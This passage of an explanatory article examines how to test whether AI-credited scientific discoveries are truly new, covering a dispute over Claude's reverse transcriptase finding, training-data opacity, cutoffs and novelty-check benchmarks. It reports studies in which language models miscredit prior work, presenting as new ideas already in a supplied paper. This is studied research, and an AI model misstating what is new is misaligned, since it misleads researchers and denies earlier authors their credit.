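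Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team couldn't read them. Mestre later told CNN that the two groups had made "essentially the same finding". He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his group's finding, and said he couldn't prove that it had. He thought it more likely that existing knowledge and human guidance had contributed more to the search than Anthropic's account suggested.

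Mestre's team may have seen the repeats first, and Claude may still have found them independently. Anthropic's reply about earlier publications doesn't conflict with Mestre's claim, which is about unpublished work.

In their technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say that the session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA and recognising the unusual repeats. They link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general. If so, Claude could have noticed the repeats without having read about them. But this doesn't show why the agents looked at these enzymes in the first place, and all six researchers work for Anthropic.

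The amount of human guidance also varied by stage. The first search ran "without human intervention", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny, while in the later analysis the researchers gave the directions and Claude wrote and ran the code. Dated drafts from Copenhagen could show who saw the repeats first, but determining whether those drafts had influenced Claude would require access to the training data.

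*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a different complaint from some biologists. They argue that spotting an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes from working out what the cluster does. On that view, neither group has finished making the discovery.

### What outsiders can't see in the training data

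Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, turns this kind of problem into a general argument. The paper first appeared in January 2026, and Mossel revised it in June. It goes roughly like this:

1. A language model may reach a result by reasoning, or it may reproduce somebody's work without credit.
2. The output can look the same in both cases. What separates them is whether the training data contained something very similar.
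3. The main commercial developers don't release their training data, so nobody outside can look.
4. A claim that the model reasoned its way to a new result is therefore impossible to refute, and a scientific claim has to be refutable.

Opening the data would not fully solve the problem, because the same idea might appear there in another language or notation. Mossel also describes how a false claim can arise without anybody lying, when the model reports that it searched and found no earlier result and the user takes this as proof that the result is new.

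Mossel wants anyone who credits an AI system with a discovery to release four things: the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model with its weights, and the full transcript of prompts and replies. IBM has released the first three for its Granite models. The transcript is the easiest to provide, and it would show how much the researchers told the model. Mossel also wants reports of failed attempts.

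The argument is convincing about how a model reached its answer, but weaker about whether the answer is new to the world. Bloom and Parcak refuted two claims of novelty by pointing to earlier publications, without seeing any training data. Such claims can be refuted this way even though nobody can prove them completely.

### How much does a training cutoff help?

Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. If a model's data ended in January and a result first appeared that June, the model can't have memorised the paper reporting it.

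A result may be public before the paper that reports it, because researchers give talks, post code and circulate theses, sometimes years before they publish. A model's stated training cutoff may also cover only the main stage of training, and developers can add newer material later. An agent that can search the web can find a result it never memorised, so the cutoff is useful only together with a log of the pages the agent opened.

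A problem posed in 2026 may also be one that a German chemist solved in 1931 under another name, and a 2025 cutoff does not rule that out. The cutoff also doesn't account for private material that entered the training data, which was Mestre's original worry.

Mossel suggests comparing how well models answer questions about older and newer knowledge. If a model solves 60% of problems published before its training cutoff and 55% of those published afterwards, memory probably didn't help much. If the second figure were 15%, memory would be a likely explanation, though the newer problems might also be harder. The researcher would need to match the two sets for difficulty, perhaps by having people who had seen neither set try both.

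### Can software check for novelty?

Many automated research systems include a novelty check, which searches for similar papers and rejects ideas that seem too close to them. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these checks and its own, ClaimNov, on 1,060 research proposals in AI.

It is hard to say for certain that an idea is new, so they built four sets of proposals in which the right answer was reasonably clear:

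- **Disguised papers (400).** A language model rewrote each of 100 recent papers in four ways, from a change of voice to a complete restructuring. A check should reject the proposal when the original paper is among the papers it can search, and accept it when the researchers take the original out. All the originals appeared after the judging model's training data ended. The main results use 380 of these proposals.
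- **Ideas that people later published (400).** A model generated 3,000 ideas from 30 papers. Another model then looked for ideas that the earlier literature didn't contain but that later papers at least partly realised. A check should accept these.
- **Disputed papers (160).** In each case, a conference reviewer had said that an earlier paper already established one of the contributions. A check should find that earlier paper.
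- **Mixed proposals (100).** These combine an apparently new idea with one known contribution. A check should accept the proposal and name the source of the known part.

The table shows how often each check rejected a proposal. A good check would have a high number in the first column and low numbers in the other two.

| Check | Disguised papers | Same proposals, original removed | Ideas that people later published |
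|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 100% | 94% | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 100% | 24% | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 95% | 31% | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 3.8% |
| ARC | 22% | 0% | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

The filter by Si and colleagues caught every disguised paper because it rejected nearly everything. ScholarEval wrongly rejected no proposals because it rejected none under the pass mark that Liu and colleagues chose for it. Only CoI-Agent and ClaimNov did well on all three measures, and the difference between them isn't statistically clear after accounting for the many proposals that came from the same papers.

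### Checking one claim at a time

Most of the older checks judge a proposal as a whole. ClaimNov first has a language model split the proposal into its main claims, usually two or three. For each claim, it finds the most similar claims in earlier papers and rates how fully each one covers the new claim, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (completely). It converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and combines them, starting with the best match:

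coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …).

If three earlier claims have ratings of 5, 3 and 1, then e₁ = 1, e₂ = 0.5 and e₃ = 0, and the coverage is 1.25 / 1.75 = 0.71.

If one of ten earlier claims fully covers the new claim and the other nine are unrelated, the formula gives a coverage of only 0.50, even though a single earlier paper is enough to make a claim old. ClaimNov therefore doesn't rely on this number alone. A stronger language model reads the claims, matches and ratings, and makes the final decision.

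Listing the claims cut the share of later-published ideas that the model rejected to 1.5%, from 11.8% when the same model judged from the most similar abstracts alone. But a rule that rejected any proposal with one known central claim raised that share to 56.8%. Most good research builds on earlier work, so a novelty check has to allow for known parts.

ClaimNov accepted 91 of the 100 mixed proposals, compared with 76 for CoI-Agent. It was much worse at identifying the source of the known part. It ranked the right paper first in only 25 cases, while an ordinary keyword search using the whole proposal did so in 74. On the disputed papers, its choice of earlier source matched the human reviewer's 21% of the time.

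### Why the error rates would be worse in practice

In these tests, the researchers supplied about 20 papers to compare with each disguised proposal, including the original. A real check has to find the original among millions of papers. If its search found the original only half the time, ClaimNov would catch about 97% of the copies whose original was found and 5% of the rest, or about 51% overall.

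The test sets also have weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both the disguises and the new ideas and also served as the judge, and models may treat their own writing differently. An idea that people later published may also have appeared earlier in a paper outside the collection. Liu and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also acknowledge that they tested only AI research, where papers are mostly in English and free to read. Old engineering reports and patents would be harder to search.

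An agent that finds the earlier work may still fail to credit it. In *RINI*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a paper that already contained the central idea and asked them for a research proposal. The models recognised the paper as relevant in 137 of 175 proposals but properly credited it with the idea in only 61. Some proposals presented another detail as new instead, but 37 of 71 such details were also in the paper.

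When the researchers gave the models the earlier paper, told them what it established and asked for a correction, the models fixed only 39% of the proposals that needed one. A procedure that matched each claim with a passage in the paper, then changed only the affected sentences, fixed 72%. An agent's related-work section can therefore cite the right paper and still misstate what is new.

### Tests that make a claim more believable

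A failed search is evidence of novelty, but its strength depends on how good the search was. Let p be the chance, before searching, that the result is already known, and s the chance that the search would find it if it were. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the result is known falls to

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

If 30% of an agent's results are already known, and a search for earlier work finds 80% of known results, then about 8% of the results with no match are rediscoveries. If the search finds only 40% of known results, that share rises to about 20%. Researchers rarely know what share of known results their search finds, but they can estimate it by running the same search on results they know are old.

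A literature search works better when it checks one specific claim at a time. "A faster way to multiply 4×4 matrices" is too vague to check. A checkable claim specifies the number of multiplications, the kind of entries and whether the entries must commute, and each of these details leads to different papers. In many fields, comparing the objects themselves works better than comparing descriptions of them. A program can rotate and reflect a circle packing to see whether it matches a known one, or compare a DNA sequence with a database. The comparison must ignore differences that specialists would consider trivial, which was the difficulty with MatterGen's compound.

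Specialists know of results that the databases leave out. Parcak recognised the problem with the Maya site almost at once, and Shipman said that many researchers knew about the viral systems, although Anthropic was aware of no publication describing them. If a specialist would independently recognise 80% of known results, adding that person to a search that finds 80% of them would reduce the chance that the result is already known from 8% to less than 2%. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because specialists also read the literature that the search covers. A researcher who is worried about being scooped can deposit a dated copy of the result before consulting a specialist.

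Using problems posed after the training cutoff helps rule out memory, especially if the person who set them has kept the answer private. Hiding the best known value from the agent also helps, because a prompt that includes it, as ShinkaEvolve's original circle-packing prompt did, gives the agent a target and may help the model recognise the problem. If the agent reaches the same value without being shown it, more of the credit can go to the search.

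But hiding the value doesn't erase it from the model's weights. Claude Opus 5 recalled the lowest points of some standard test functions, and did worse when Hu and colleagues disguised the functions. Researchers can disguise many design problems in the same way, by changing the units, renaming the variables and shifting the scale, as long as this doesn't also remove physical knowledge that the agent is supposed to use.

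### What a rediscovery is good for

The best way to test a new method is on problems with known answers, because someone can tell whether it has succeeded. BACON, an early machine-discovery program, looked for constant ratios and products in tables of measurements. Given the planets' distances from the Sun and their orbital periods, it could recover Kepler's third law, that distance³ / period² is the same for all of them. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth and takes 11.86 years to orbit it, and 5.2³ and 11.86² are both about 141.

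The program BACON rediscovered Kepler's third law, which astronomers had known since 1619. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that BACON mattered because it showed how a machine could carry out part of the process of discovery, step by step. A language model that produced the same law would show much less, since its training data certainly included material about Kepler. To repeat the test fairly, one would have to invent a solar system with a different law.

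Rediscoveries can also help interpret failures. If an agent finds the hidden best answer to 18 of 20 solved problems and then can't improve on the record for a similar open one, the record is probably hard to beat. If it finds only two of the 20, its failure on the open problem is almost no evidence of that.

Forgotten results are worth recovering for their own sake, as the Erdős search showed. Sometimes the pieces of a result are all in print, but nobody has put them together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked fish oil to changes in the blood, including lower viscosity, while others linked high viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers turn white and numb in the cold. No paper connected fish oil to Raynaud's. Swanson suggested that it might help, and in 1989 a small clinical trial found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients whose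 Raynaud's had no underlying disease.
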